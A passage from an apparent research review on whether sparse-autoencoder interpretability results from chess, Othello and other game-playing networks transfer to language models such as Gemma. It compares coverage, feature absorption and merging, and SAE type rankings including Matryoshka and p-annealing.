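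A dictionary of 8,192 perfectly clear features about openings and time trouble would get a description score of 1 but very low coverage, so comparing a coverage score from chess with a description score from Gemma is close to meaningless.

### If games are the easy case

Dictionary failures on board games imply worse failures in language models only if text contains at least as much of whatever causes them. People often argue that dictionaries must miss more in a language model because they miss half of the single facts in games, even though the rules supply a clean list of concepts, the networks are small, and linear probes read the concepts almost perfectly.

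The usual reply is that a board is unusually dense, since in any Othello position a third of the 192 statements about its squares are true. The maze transformers fit this explanation well, because their code is sparse and one of the two needed only a single feature per connection.

The chess results are evidence that density is not the whole explanation. At most 32 of the 768 piece placements hold at once, or 4%, while about 34 of Othello's 128 disc facts hold in an average position, or 27%. If density were the main problem, chess should have higher coverage than Othello. Instead, chess has 0.48 and Othello has 0.52, or 0.78 if the published Othello figure has the scoring fault that Cao and colleagues describe. Chess coverage is lower partly because some facts are rare. For example, a dictionary has few chances to learn that a black queen is on h7. Recurring groups of pieces are probably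 another reason.

If recurring groups cause the problem, language is no less prone to it than games. Words and topics often occur together in text, and absorption damages first-letter features even though each word has only one first letter.

The reply rebuts the claim that language must be worse, but it doesn't show that language is easy. The evidence supports a narrower conclusion, that a dictionary may have no single feature for a known fact even when the network stores that fact linearly. This has happened in chess and Othello networks and in Gemma. The size of the shortfall in one doesn't predict its size in another, and rare concepts, which a list of chess concepts mostly leaves out, may well be the larger problem in text.

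### Rankings of methods

Even if SAE scores on games don't carry over to language models, the ranking of SAE types might. A developer could then choose an SAE type by testing on Othello, where testing takes little compute and the answers are known, and use it on a language model. This works only if the types score differently in both domains and the same ones score best.

Dictionary types do differ on Othello, where board reconstruction varied widely among the eight types Cao and colleagues compared. SAEBench covers seven types, and five appear in both studies: standard ReLU, p-annealing, gated, TopK and BatchTopK. The Othello study lacks the Matryoshka type, which did best in SAEBench. With only five shared types, the two rankings would also have to agree almost perfectly to suggest a real relationship. Two unrelated rankings of five items match exactly once in 120 cases, and differ by at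 most one swap of neighbours once in 24. Cao and colleagues plot each type's board score but print only the range, so calculating an exact rank correlation would require their data.

The direct evidence comes from Matryoshka sparse autoencoders, and it is evidence against results transferring from games to language models. In SAEBench, Karvonen and colleagues find that this type does best on five of eight language-model measures in the usual range of sparsity (absorption, RAVEL, sparse probing, spurious correlation removal and targeted probe perturbation). On chess it tied with the other types, so researchers who used chess to decide whether to develop it further would probably have dropped it.

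Part of its lead in language is less certain than it looks. Chanin advises against using two of those measures, spurious correlation removal and targeted probe perturbation. Without them, three of the five wins remain. The lead on absorption is far too large to be noise, but the design targets absorption, and the absorption test covers only first letters.

The tie on chess is puzzling, because nesting should discourage merged features. In the earlier Othello calculation, describing the board takes 192 features with one per square and state, or 288 with pairs of squares. If the smallest nested dictionary had 250 features, it would have room for all the single-square features but not for all the pairs. The same should hold in chess. Either merging isn't the main reason for low coverage, or the smallest nested dictionary in the chess experiment was too large to discourage it. Bussmann and colleagues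 do find less merging with a Matryoshka dictionary in Gemma. A second SAE trained on the feature directions explained 42% of their variance for the Matryoshka dictionary and 55% for BatchTopK.

P-annealing did well on coverage in chess and Othello, but in SAEBench, Matryoshka beat it and five other types on most measures. These results don't conflict, because the chess experiments didn't include Matryoshka at first. Still, p-annealing's success on board games didn't indicate that another design would do better on text.

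When scored on the logits, Xiao and Wilson's method helps in one domain and hurts in the other. Their result concerns reconstruction, and the unequal training lengths weaken it, but it is the only comparison here that applies the same measure to both domains. Three comparisons are too few to rule out that results carry over from games to language when the methods are more similar, such as gated and standard SAEs. But they are enough to show that a method that wins on Othello is worth trying on language and still needs to be tested there.

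### If nothing carries over

The opposite view, that games and language have too little in common for either to inform the other, is right only if the causes of failure in games are peculiar to games. Some are, since language models don't store a 64-square board relative to the player to move and a Sokoban agent's channels line up with its concepts because of its architecture.

Other causes come from the dictionary itself. The proof that absorption lowers the loss and the arithmetic of merging apply whether the concepts are words or game discs. Absorption occurs in language-model SAEs, and merging would produce a gap like the one between coverage and board reconstruction.

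Some lessons about measurement also apply in both domains. Reconstruction scores did not reflect the advantage of larger dictionaries on chess and Othello, or of Matryoshka dictionaries on Gemma. Raw coordinates were strong baselines in both domains, beating SAE features in Sokoban and in Xiao and Wilson's label tests.

Xiao and Wilson also came close to directly testing whether findings from data with known answers predict results on data without them. Their formula uses only the geometry of the training data to forecast whether removing the multipliers will help an SAE activate the right features. On twelve new synthetic settings with three runs each, it got the direction right in all 36 cases. For label detection in the language models, forecasts from training data were less accurate than predicting no difference. That prediction was hard to beat because the actual differences were small,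 under 0.01 AUROC in eight of the twelve settings on the two models held back for the test. Still, relying on the formula's perfect synthetic record would not have led to better choices in the language models.
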